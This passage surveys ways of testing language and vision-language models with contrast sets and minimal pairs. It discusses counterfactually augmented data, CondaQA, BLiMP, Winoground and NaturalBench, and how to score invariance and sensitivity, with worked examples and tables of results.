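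The parsing result is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Although the phrase could reasonably belong only to the noun or the verb, the parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost always decided from the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar. That test would be unlikely to reveal the problem because any particular combination of words is rare.

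Contrast sets could also lower scores because they are harder or contain mistakes. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 anchors from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each anchor. Nobody answered examples they had written.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
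| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

On IMDb, added difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop in score. On Quoref, people lost nearly half as many points as the model did, so the edits probably made the questions harder. Some edits added a reasoning step, such as asking for the name of a person's father instead of the person's own name, and others put extra sentences between a name and the phrase that refers to it.

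Some DROP edits also added reasoning steps, and no human check covered DROP. In a sample of 100 edits, the model did best on the questions with added steps, with an F1 of 67.5. It scored 53.2 when the edit inverted part of a question's meaning, such as by changing "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when the edit reordered events. Extra steps are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the model's score fell.

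These models date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Later tests with related designs give mixed results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt was 97% accurate on a contrastive test of translating words that refer back to something earlier in the text, while nllb-200, a dedicated translation model, was 64% accurate.

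The results are worse for language models that review research papers. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) edits whole papers in two ways. Some edits don't affect a paper's soundness, such as changing American spelling to British, while others damage its reasoning. The automatic reviewers made an over-invariant error by failing to detect the faulty reasoning.

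### Revisions by crowdworkers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had already collected label-changing edits from crowdworkers. They asked workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers inserted sarcasm, replaced adjectives and changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Each review took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. Data that pairs each example with a revised version that has a different label is called counterfactually augmented data.

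Kaushik and colleagues collected similar revisions for SNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset. These revisions provide a nearly exact check of the argument about artifacts. For each original pair, workers rewrote the first sentence twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the second sentence alone. Kaushik and colleagues then tested a model trained on only the second sentences of 500,000 original pairs.

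This model got 69.0% of the original pairs right by using artifacts in the second sentence. It had to be wrong on both revisions of any pair it got right, and right on exactly one revision of any pair it got wrong, so its accuracy on the revisions should have been about (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5%. Its measured accuracy was 15.4%. BERT, which saw both sentences, fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on the revisions.

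Kaushik and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on original film reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested each one on both types. Each cell of the table below gives accuracy on original reviews, then on revised reviews. The SVM is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network.

| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
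| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 3,400, half original and half revised | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

When trained on original reviews alone, the SVM did little better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data a review containing "horror" usually appears once with each label, and the word no longer predicts sentiment. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, combined training lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points but raised it on revised ones by 9.0 points.

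The expert edits of IMDb reviews were harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits. Gardner and colleagues edited reviews from the same collection and tested the same BERT setup as the crowd study. Accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. In the crowd study's closest equivalent, which used 19,000 original reviews for training, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.3%.

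### Whether training on revisions helps

Kaushik and colleagues found that combined training also helped on unfamiliar kinds of text. BERT's accuracy was 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% after training on the same number of original reviews. Results for NLI were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that adding revisions was no better than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

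*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. A useful feature that editors never change looks like an artifact, so a model trained on the edits learns to ignore it. For example, if a picture shows two children eating pizza, "the two children are eating" is true, and an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, as "horror" does in the film reviews, so the model learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number. But the number also matters, since changing "two" to "three" would make the sentence false. Leaving the other words unchanged makes such edits good for exposing shortcuts, but it can also make them bad training data.

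They make this precise with a linear model in which the useful and spurious features carry equally strong signals. If editors change every useful feature, training produces the ideal model, which ignores the spurious ones. If editors change only some, training on the edits can be worse than training without them. This happens when the changed features carry less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the useful signal (measured by its squared strength).

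Human editors leave many useful features unchanged. When two workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study revised the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. Joshi and He sorted the NLI revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using the same amount of data each time. After training on edits that inserted words, the model was 79.3% accurate on other insertions but 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation. After training on ordinary SNLI examples, it was 74.9% and 69.3% accurate, respectively. With the amount of data fixed, accuracy on unfamiliar text from MNLI rose as they included more types of edit.

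The revisions helped most when data was scarce and the model was weak. On MNLI, they beat ordinary SNLI data only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With a small training set, BERT scored 60.2% with revisions and 59.7% without them, while RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about whether editors change enough different features than about whether revisions can help. An incomplete set of edits is less of a problem in testing than in training, because it leaves some faults undetected but doesn't teach the model to ignore anything.

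### CondaQA

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built CONDAQA, a dataset that tests invariance and sensitivity on the same passage. Crowdworkers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and made three edits to each. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit removes the negation. The workers also wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions.

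One passage describes a ban on both selling alcohol and carrying it outside the home. The scope edit limits the ban to sales. The other two edits and the questions in this table are invented to complete the example.

| Version | Could a shop sell beer? | Could someone take wine to a friend's house? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling and carrying alcohol were illegal (original) | No | No |
| Selling and carrying alcohol were against the law (paraphrase) | No | No |
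| Selling was illegal but carrying was legal (scope) | No | Yes |
| Selling and carrying alcohol were legal (affirmative) | Yes | Yes |

The same edit can belong in K(x) for one question and C(x) for another, as the scope edit does here. In the actual dataset, scope edits changed 70.6% of the answers and affirmative edits changed 77.7%. Five other people answered each question in the development and test sets, and Ravichander and colleagues generally kept only questions on which at least four agreed.

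They measured consistency on all four versions together, and also on the original paired with each type of edit.

| | Accuracy | All four versions | With paraphrase | With scope edit | With affirmative edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 47.8% | 1.4% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| BERT-Large | 46.3% | 2.2% | 44.2% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | 73.3% | 42.2% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
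| People | 91.9% | 81.6% | 93.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

The top row is a constant predictor. It gets 51.5% of paraphrase pairs right, more than BERT-Large, so a paraphrase test alone would have ranked it as the better model. But it gets all four versions right for only 1.4% of questions.

UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model in the study, did much better but made the same kind of error. Among the questions it answered correctly for the original passage, it was right on 91.0% of scope edits that left the correct answer unchanged and 63.2% of those that changed it. The model changed its prediction in only 43.5% of 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changed the correct answer.

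The paraphrase edits also unintentionally removed an artifact. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) found that 40.5% of the paraphrases express the original meaning without any negation, as when an editor replaces "not homogeneous" with "heterogeneous". A model that treats the absence of a negating word as a sign that the meaning has changed would therefore get some of the paraphrases wrong. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) still uses CondaQA as the main test of its training methods.

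### Training on whole bundles

Models usually learn from each question separately, even when the training data contains several versions of it. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) instead trained models on bundles of related questions, comparing the scores the model gave to each combination of question and answer. A bundle might ask which of two plant groups, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species (Marsilea) and which has fewer (Brabejum).

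A model that ignores "more" and "fewer" might give Marsilea a score of 3 and Brabejum a score of 1 for both questions. In ordinary training on the "more" question, these scores give the correct answer a probability of 88%, so the model changes little. Bundle training can also use contrastive estimation, which holds the answer fixed and trains the model to pick the question it belongs to. Marsilea has the same score for both questions, so the right question gets a probability of only 50%. The model can raise that only by using the word that differs. Dua and colleagues found some of the bundles in existing data and created others automatically, so their method does not depend on people writing every edit.

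Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, report that contrastive estimation raised the accuracy of T5, an older language model, from 65.7% to 76.6% and its consistency from 52.1% to 64.7% on a version of ROPES that includes edited examples. The method doesn't reliably teach a model to handle negation, however. When they tried it on CondaQA with UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best combination of ordinary and contrastive training raised consistency on scope pairs only from 56.1% to 58.7%. With a smaller model, contrastive training alone lowered it from 42.9% to 40.3%.

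### Whether the edits are valid

If an edited example has the wrong label, a perfect model will fail the whole contrast set. People make such mistakes even when researchers check their work. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers verify each NLI revision and discarded about 9% of the data.

Language models are cheaper editors than people, but they don't reliably change a text's label when asked to. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts so that a different label would apply, then showed samples to 90 people. According to the participants, every sampled SNLI edit changed the label, but only 62% to 87% of the news edits changed the topic and 42% to 73% of the film review edits changed the sentiment, depending on the model and prompting method. The participants agreed with each other only moderately, so some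 of the edited texts were probably ambiguous.

Having another language model check the edits didn't solve the problem. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed differed from the participants' by 22.78 percentage points on average. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

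Label-preserving edits seem easier. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, a single reviewer checked 100 edits that a language model had already accepted. The edits were supposed to remove a suspected shortcut feature and keep the label. The label was still correct in 94 of them (90% for NLI and 98% for online comments), and 98 had removed the feature properly. The audit left out rejected edits, so it doesn't measure how often the editing model succeeds. Gardner and colleagues had anticipated the difference and recommended automating only the easier edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct label usually has to be able to do the task already.

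When an edit changes several features at once, a classifier could get both versions right by noticing only one of the changes. In one of the expert IMDb edits, "promising" became "perfect", "copious" became "hilarious", and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience now creates a deep connection. This edit is a fair test of whether a model can follow a change of opinion, but it reveals little about which words the model uses. Changing "once" to "before" is more informative because the model has only one change to notice.

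Edited text can also be unnatural. One of the ROPES edits produced a sentence about frogs that are hard to see "when on stormy days in the plants", and a model might fail on it because the wording is strange. Generated text can be more fluent. In *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark built from generated texts and their counterfactual versions, people rated the texts 4.79 out of 5 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. They gave the counterfactuals 4.44 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a world where only the chosen feature was different. But an editor can fail to change the label, as the film review edits show, and a fluency rating wouldn't detect that.

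Editors also introduce artifacts. BERT distinguished revised film reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Joshi and He found that sentences with a negating word were even more likely to be contradictions in the NLI revisions than in ordinary SNLI data. Models trained on the revisions were 49.6% accurate on a test designed to counter this shortcut, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary examples. Ravichander and colleagues found few such artifacts in CondaQA. Given only the passage, a BERT model identified the type of edit only slightly better than chance.

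New artifacts do the most damage when a model can learn them, so Gardner and colleagues recommend against providing training data made in the same way as the contrast sets. A model trained on such data could learn the editors' habits and pass without learning the task.

### Why passing proves little

Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model is wrong near an anchor but can't confirm that it is right there. Editors can label only a few of the many possible edits, and a model may fail on one that nobody thought of. For example, the adjective-only rule passes a contrast set made from "the pizza is great" and "the pizza is awful" although it ignores negation. Contrast consistency is therefore an upper bound on how often a model is right on every small edit of an anchor.

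This limit also applies to ordinary test sets and adversarial examples, which contain only some of the possible inputs. Contrast sets give a tighter bound on a model's behaviour near each anchor because their members are close together. But a failure counts against the model only if the new label is correct, and it identifies a shortcut only if the edit left the suspected artifact in place without making the example harder in some other way.

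## Minimal pairs in tests of language and vision models

Linguists call two words a "minimal pair" if they differ in one sound, such as "pat" and "bat". These words mean different things, so the difference between "p" and "b" matters in English. In tests of models, a minimal pair is any two inputs that differ in one small respect that matters to the task. An anchor and one label-changing edit form a minimal pair, which is also the smallest contrast set that can detect a constant predictor.

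Testers use minimal pairs in two ways. In a comparison test, the model scores each member of the pair and passes if the right one scores higher. In a classification test, the model answers each member separately and passes only if both answers are right.

### Comparing two sentences or judging each one

*BLiMP* (2019) tests English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which cover 12 grammatical phenomena. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote, and crowdworkers checked the labels. One pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a tester can compare the probabilities of the two sentences. Earlier tests of this kind required training a classifier on top of the model, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023)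 points out.

In a classification version, the model would judge whether each sentence is grammatical. The table shows how four imaginary models would do on the two versions. The third model gives every grammatical sentence a score of 0.9 and every ungrammatical one 0.8, and it classifies any sentence scoring above 0.5 as grammatical.

| Model | Comparisons won | Single answers right | Pairs with both answers right |
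|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ties only | 50% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right order, wrong threshold | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constant predictor's result on the comparison test depends on how the tester treats ties. It gets 0% if the right sentence must score strictly higher, and about 50% if the tester breaks ties at random. On the classification test, it always gets exactly one of the two answers in a pair right, so it never gets both right.

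The third model gives the same answers as a constant predictor, but a comparison test can't detect this because anything the model adds to the scores of both members of a pair cancels out. A comparison test therefore measures whether a model scores two inputs differently, and a classification test also measures whether that difference changes the model's answer.

### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to models that match images with captions. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four experts wrote the captions and found photographs to match. The format borrows from Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences where a small change alters what a pronoun refers to.

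The model scores every combination of image and caption. Write s₀₁ for the score of image 0 with caption 1, and so on, so that s₀₀ and s₁₁ belong to the correct combinations. An example can earn three points:

Text score: s₀₀ > s₀₁ and s₁₁ > s₁₀ (each image prefers its own caption).

Image score: s₀₀ > s₁₀ and s₁₁ > s₀₁ (each caption prefers its own image).

Group score: all four inequalities hold.

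The names are easy to mix up, and *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses "text score" and "image score" the other way round.

A constant predictor fails all four inequalities. A model that ignores the image scores the same caption higher both times, so it never earns the text score, and its image comparisons are ties. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score, so its text comparisons are ties, and it scores the same image higher both times.

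### Chance levels

Suppose a model assigns four independent random scores, with no ties. The text score depends on two comparisons that share no scores, so the chance of passing is ½ × ½ = ¼. The same is true of the image score.

For the group score, s₀₀ and s₁₁ must each be higher than both s₀₁ and s₁₀, so the two correct combinations must have the two highest scores. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to have the two highest scores, so the chance that the correct pair does is 1/6, or 16.7%.

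The text and image scores on Winoground are not independent, because they use the same four numbers. A random model passes the text comparisons one time in four, and when it does, it passes the image comparisons two times out of three, so its chance of passing both is 1/6, or 16.7%. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, gives the chance level as 6.3%, which is ¼ times ¼ and would be correct only if the two scores were independent. That figure makes the 9.0% group score of CLIP, an older image-and-text model, look better than guessing when it is worse.

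Under a more lenient rule, the model passes if the correct image–caption pairs have a higher total score than the incorrect pairs, that is, if s₀₀ + s₁₁ > s₀₁ + s₁₀. A random model passes with probability ½, since it is equally likely to favour either of the two possible matchings. For k images and k captions, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) prove in *Test-Time Matching* that a random model passes with probability (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! under the group rule and 1/k! under the matching rule. For k = 3, these probabilities are 1/60 and 1/6.

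### Results since 2022

None of the 19 models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on the group score. The best, VinVL, scored 14.5%, while crowdworkers scored 85.5%. Models did especially badly when both photographs came from the same series and so showed similar people and backgrounds. On those examples, 12 of the 19 models had a group score of zero, while people scored 91.3%. CLIP did best on the 26 examples where the swap also changed the role of the words, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", with a text score of 80.8% compared with 30.8% overall.

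Similar models still scored poorly three years later. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.3% for SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer model that, like CLIP, embeds the image and the caption separately and compares the embeddings. Models that generate text have done much better, as Bhattacharya's results for LLaVA and Qwen3-VL show.

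| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |

Bhattacharya raised Qwen3-VL's group score to 66.0% by splitting each caption into subject-relation-object statements. The model first picked the statements relevant to the image and then judged the match. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from April 2025, scored 69.8% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Both results are far above chance, so the original finding no longer holds for capable models.

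Some failures are also unrelated to word order. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) counts 106 examples with unrealistic or awkward text or images. A model could fail on these because it doesn't recognise what the picture shows.

### Whether the group score understates what models can do

Random scores would pass 16.7% of the examples, so the scores of a model that passes 8% must be systematic. Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem is the group score, which can count a model as wrong even when the model favours the correct matching overall. When they counted such cases as correct, SigLIP-B16's score rose from 10.3% to 67.0% and GPT-4.1's from 69.8% to 91.4%.

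The scores below, invented for illustration, show how the two rules can disagree.

| | "the tree is in the shopping cart" | "the shopping cart is in the tree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a tree in a cart | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Photo of a cart in a tree | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so the model gets credit on the text score. But the second caption scores higher with the first photo (0.30) than with its own (0.27), so the model gets no credit on the image and group scores. The correct pairings still have a higher total than the incorrect ones, 0.59 to 0.55. The first photo scores higher than the second with both captions, perhaps because the tree and the cart are easier to see in it.

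Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measure how often this happens. Let aᵢ be image i's average score over the two captions, and bᵢ half the amount by which it prefers caption 0. A little algebra shows that the model earns the image score only if

b₀ − b₁ > |a₀ − a₁|

while the matching rule requires only b₀ − b₁ > 0. In the example, b₀ − b₁ is 0.02 and the gap between the averages is 0.05. Across five versions of CLIP and SigLIP, 60% to 64% of the failures on the image score were of this kind.

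They also remove the gap directly by averaging the two caption embeddings and deleting that direction from each image embedding. Each image's two scores then add up to zero, so neither image has a general advantage. The caption embeddings have equal length, so their average is perpendicular to their difference, and deleting it never changes which caption scores higher for an image. Every example that passes the text test now passes the group test too. For CLIP, the group score rose from 9.0% to 31.0%, the same as its text score.

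The correction works only if the tester knows which two captions are competing. Deleting the average of an unrelated pair lowered CLIP's group score to 7.0%. A search engine with one query and many images wouldn't have the second caption, so the general advantage of some images would still cause mistakes.

CLIP scored the correct matching higher than the swapped one in 64.5% of examples, more than twice its text score. In 33.5% of all examples, the correct matching won even though CLIP scored the wrong caption higher for one of the two images. If it had done so for both, the swapped matching would have won. CLIP therefore chose the same caption for both images, but by a wider margin for the image that caption described. The matching rule gives full credit for this over-invariant error.

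The higher scores should also be compared with their higher chance level. CLIP scores 64.5%, against 50% for random scores, and its text score is 31.0%, against 25%. Zhu and colleagues are right that the group score made such models look worse than guessing for a reason unrelated to word order, but CLIP is still only modestly better than guessing when that effect is removed.

Zhu and colleagues reply that training a model on the matching it scores highest can turn a correct matching into a correct group score. This is true, but by their own calculation the same step would raise a random model from 16.7% to 50%, because it supplies the information that each image has exactly one caption in the group. They also propose test-time matching, which repeatedly trains a model on its most confident matchings from the test set, without using the correct answers. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.0% to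 72.5%, a real gain of 5.5 points under a fixed rule, unlike the 57 points that came from changing the rule.

They also report that GPT-4.1's 91.4% exceeds the human score of 85.5%, but the two numbers come from different tests. The crowdworkers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. Thrush and colleagues used the share who said yes as the score, and expected people to do substantially better if shown all four items together. GPT-4.1 scored about 16 points lower than people under the rule used for people.

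### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses two images and two questions in a classification test. Many earlier tests of visual question answering contain questions that a model can answer without the image, such as "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", since giraffes are rarely black. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on only the questions and answers from six such tests, it scored far above chance and sometimes matched a model that had seen the images.

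NaturalBench groups two images with two questions so that the answer changes whenever either the image or the question is switched. With the tree and the cart, the questions might be "Is the tree in the cart?" and "Is the cart in the tree?" A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets two of the four answers right and never answers a question correctly for both images. Group accuracy counts only groups with all four answers right. Four independent guesses are all right 1/16 of the time, so 6.3% is the correct chance level here. GPT-3.5 without images did not exceed it, even after training.

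The test uses pairs of photographs that CLIP and another model matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT wrote questions to tell the photographs in each pair apart. Two people answered each question, and it was kept only if they agreed. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image, question and answer.

| | Single answers right | Both images right for a question | Both questions right for an image | All four right |
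|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

The strongest models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap, but the pattern of errors is still informative. The second column is lower than the third for every model shown, mainly because models tend to repeat an answer when the image changes.

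The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold for saying "yes" separately for each group, so that it said "yes" to exactly two of the four combinations. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA's from 14.4% to 49.7% (the starting figures differ slightly from the table because the scoring method differed). This adjustment turns the classification test into a comparison test. Choosing two of the four combinations at random succeeds one time in six, so the chance level rises to 16.7%, the same as for Winoground's group score.

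With a similar adjustment for single questions, GPT-4o gave the right answer relatively more weight for the right image on 94.0% of questions. Without the adjustment, it answered correctly for both images on only 65.0%. The model usually detected the difference between the images, but its general bias towards one answer sometimes hid this in its final answers. *NaturalBench* acknowledges that the adjustment breaks the original task, since someone who asks about one photograph has no second photograph to use for the adjustment.

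### Preferring a sentence and producing it

Test and use also differ for language models because minimal pairs test how a model scores text, while people mostly use models to write text and rarely to score it. A model might score "the cats sleep" higher than "the cats sleeps" and still make some other mistake when it writes about cats. A model can also score the wrong sentence higher even though it almost never makes that error when it writes, as Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) show for translation systems in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*.

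One study of machine translation into German tested for errors such as replacing a noun with the vague word "Ding" ("thing") and using the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative, as some German speakers do when trying to sound correct. The researchers made a faulty copy of each human translation and checked which version a system preferred. They tested large systems and smaller "distilled" ones, which learn from a large system's output. The genitive error is very rare in machine translation, but the distilled systems preferred the correct case only 91.2% of the time, which might lead a reader to conclude that they often make it.

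Vamvas and Sennrich attribute the false alarms to the human-written sentences, which differ from anything the systems would produce. When they built the pairs from machine translations instead, the distilled systems preferred the correct case 99.6% of the time. Systems do sometimes leave out a clause, and the new pairs still showed this fault. Accuracy on that test rose from 71.3% to only 86.3%.

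The drawback of machine-written pairs is that the researchers could keep only translations they could check against the human version. This shrank the test of the genitive from 3,404 pairs to 635 and probably removed some of the harder cases. The researchers accept this loss when the aim is to predict what a system will write. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how a system copes with unusual text, such as a translation in which a customer has fixed some of the terms.

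### Length and word frequency

A difference in length, rather than the feature under test, can also determine which sentence in a pair scores higher. The usual score for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Each log-probability is zero or negative, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common correction, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) applies it to BLiMP. But this can reverse the result. If a five-token sentence scores −10 and a seven-token one scores −12.6, the shorter sentence has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average (−1.8 against −2). Neither rule is right for every purpose, so it is safer to write pairs of equal length.

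Word frequency causes a similar problem. A model that favored "store" over "stores" only because it is more common would pass the pair about Craig without using any grammar. *BLiMP* partly guards against this by testing the same rule in several ways where possible, such as changing the determiner ("those chair") instead of the noun. Its templates help control length and frequency, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* objects that they often produce implausible sentences with little variety. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart, asked annotators to reject any pair that was implausible or changed more than one feature.

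A more direct fix is to use each word once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. *Learning English with Peppa Pig* (2022) does this for a model that learns from the soundtrack and pictures of a children's cartoon. In one trial, the model gets the audio for "Peppa loves jumping" and must choose between a clip that matches it and a clip that matches "George loves jumping". In a second trial, it gets the audio for the George sentence and chooses between the same two clips. A model that always picks Peppa, the more familiar character, gets exactly one of the two trials right.

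## How to score invariance and sensitivity together

When a task has two possible labels, a model may label only one of an original input and its edited version correctly. This is an over-invariant error if the edit changed the correct label and an over-sensitive error if it did not.

| Right answers | Edit changes the label | Edit preserves the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Correct response | Correct lack of response |
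| One | Over-invariant error | Over-sensitive error |
| Neither | Response with the labels reversed | Same wrong answer twice |

A tester therefore has to count the two kinds of pair separately. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each kind, and half of the anchors are positive. A constant predictor gets one answer right in every label-changing pair. In the label-preserving pairs, it gets both right half the time and neither right the other half. A model that changes its answer after every edit, and is right on half of the anchors, gets one answer right in every label-preserving pair and gets both or neither right equally often in the label-changing pairs. If the tester pools the pairs, the two models get the same scores, with 50% accuracy, both answers right in 25% of pairs and one right in 50%.

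Papers often report accuracy and consistency but not these counts. The counts are easy to recover. Let a be the accuracy over all answers, b the share of pairs with both answers right, and o the share with exactly one right. A fully right pair contributes two right answers and a half-right pair contributes one, so a = b + o/2, which gives

o = 2(a − b)

The share of pairs with neither answer right is 1 − 2a + b. The table applies this formula to two of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, both of which pair each anchor with one label-changing edit.

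| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | a | b | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 64.7% | 46.0% | 55.3% | 17.3% | 76% | 7% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3% | 85.7% | 88.0% | 78.8% | 18% | 3% |

The parser apparently kept the same attachment in about three quarters of the pairs. That is a serious fault, but a parser that always ignored the edited phrase would still get one answer right in every pair.

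Counting these shares as over-invariant errors assumes that the model chooses between only two answers. This holds for PERSPECTRUM, which has two labels. The parser could attach a phrase to any word in the sentence, but only two words were reasonable choices. If it sometimes chose a third word, then in some of the 76% it changed its answer to a wrong one.

The calculation also requires the accuracy on the anchors. Johnson and Marasović, who average the two accuracies in the same way, assume that accuracy on the full original test set is close to accuracy on the sample that editors used. This assumption is unnecessary for parsing, because the 64.7% comes from the unedited versions of the same sentences. For PERSPECTRUM, if accuracy were four points higher on the anchors than on the full test set, the share with one right answer would be 22% instead of 18%.

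### Combining the two rates

Let I be the share of label-preserving edits after which the prediction stays the same, and S the share of label-changing pairs in which both answers are right. A tester who wants a single number can take the arithmetic mean of I and S, their product, minimum, or harmonic mean, 2IS/(I + S). The tester can also build triples of an anchor, a label-preserving edit and a label-changing edit, and count those with all three answers right. Models A and B in the table are invented.

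| Model | I | S | Mean | Product | Harmonic mean | Minimum | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guesses | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Model A | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 42.3% | 65% | 65% | 30% to 65% |

The arithmetic mean gives the constant predictor 50%, more than random guessing gets, because a perfect invariance rate makes up for a sensitivity rate of zero. Every other rule gives it zero, but these rules rank the invented models differently. A scores higher under the product and the harmonic mean, and B scores higher under the minimum. The choice of rule should depend on how much harm each error does, and the minimum makes sense if either fault alone would make a model unusable.

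The score for triples contains information that I and S lack, because a triple is fully right only if the model meets both demands at the same anchor. Model B's score would be 65% if both kinds of failure always occurred at the same anchors, and 30% if they never did. Of the five rules, this is the closest to the joint definition, which also applies to one anchor at a time. It needs a dataset with both kinds of edit for each anchor. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) provides such data for models that match images with captions. Each image has two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption that closely resembles one of them.

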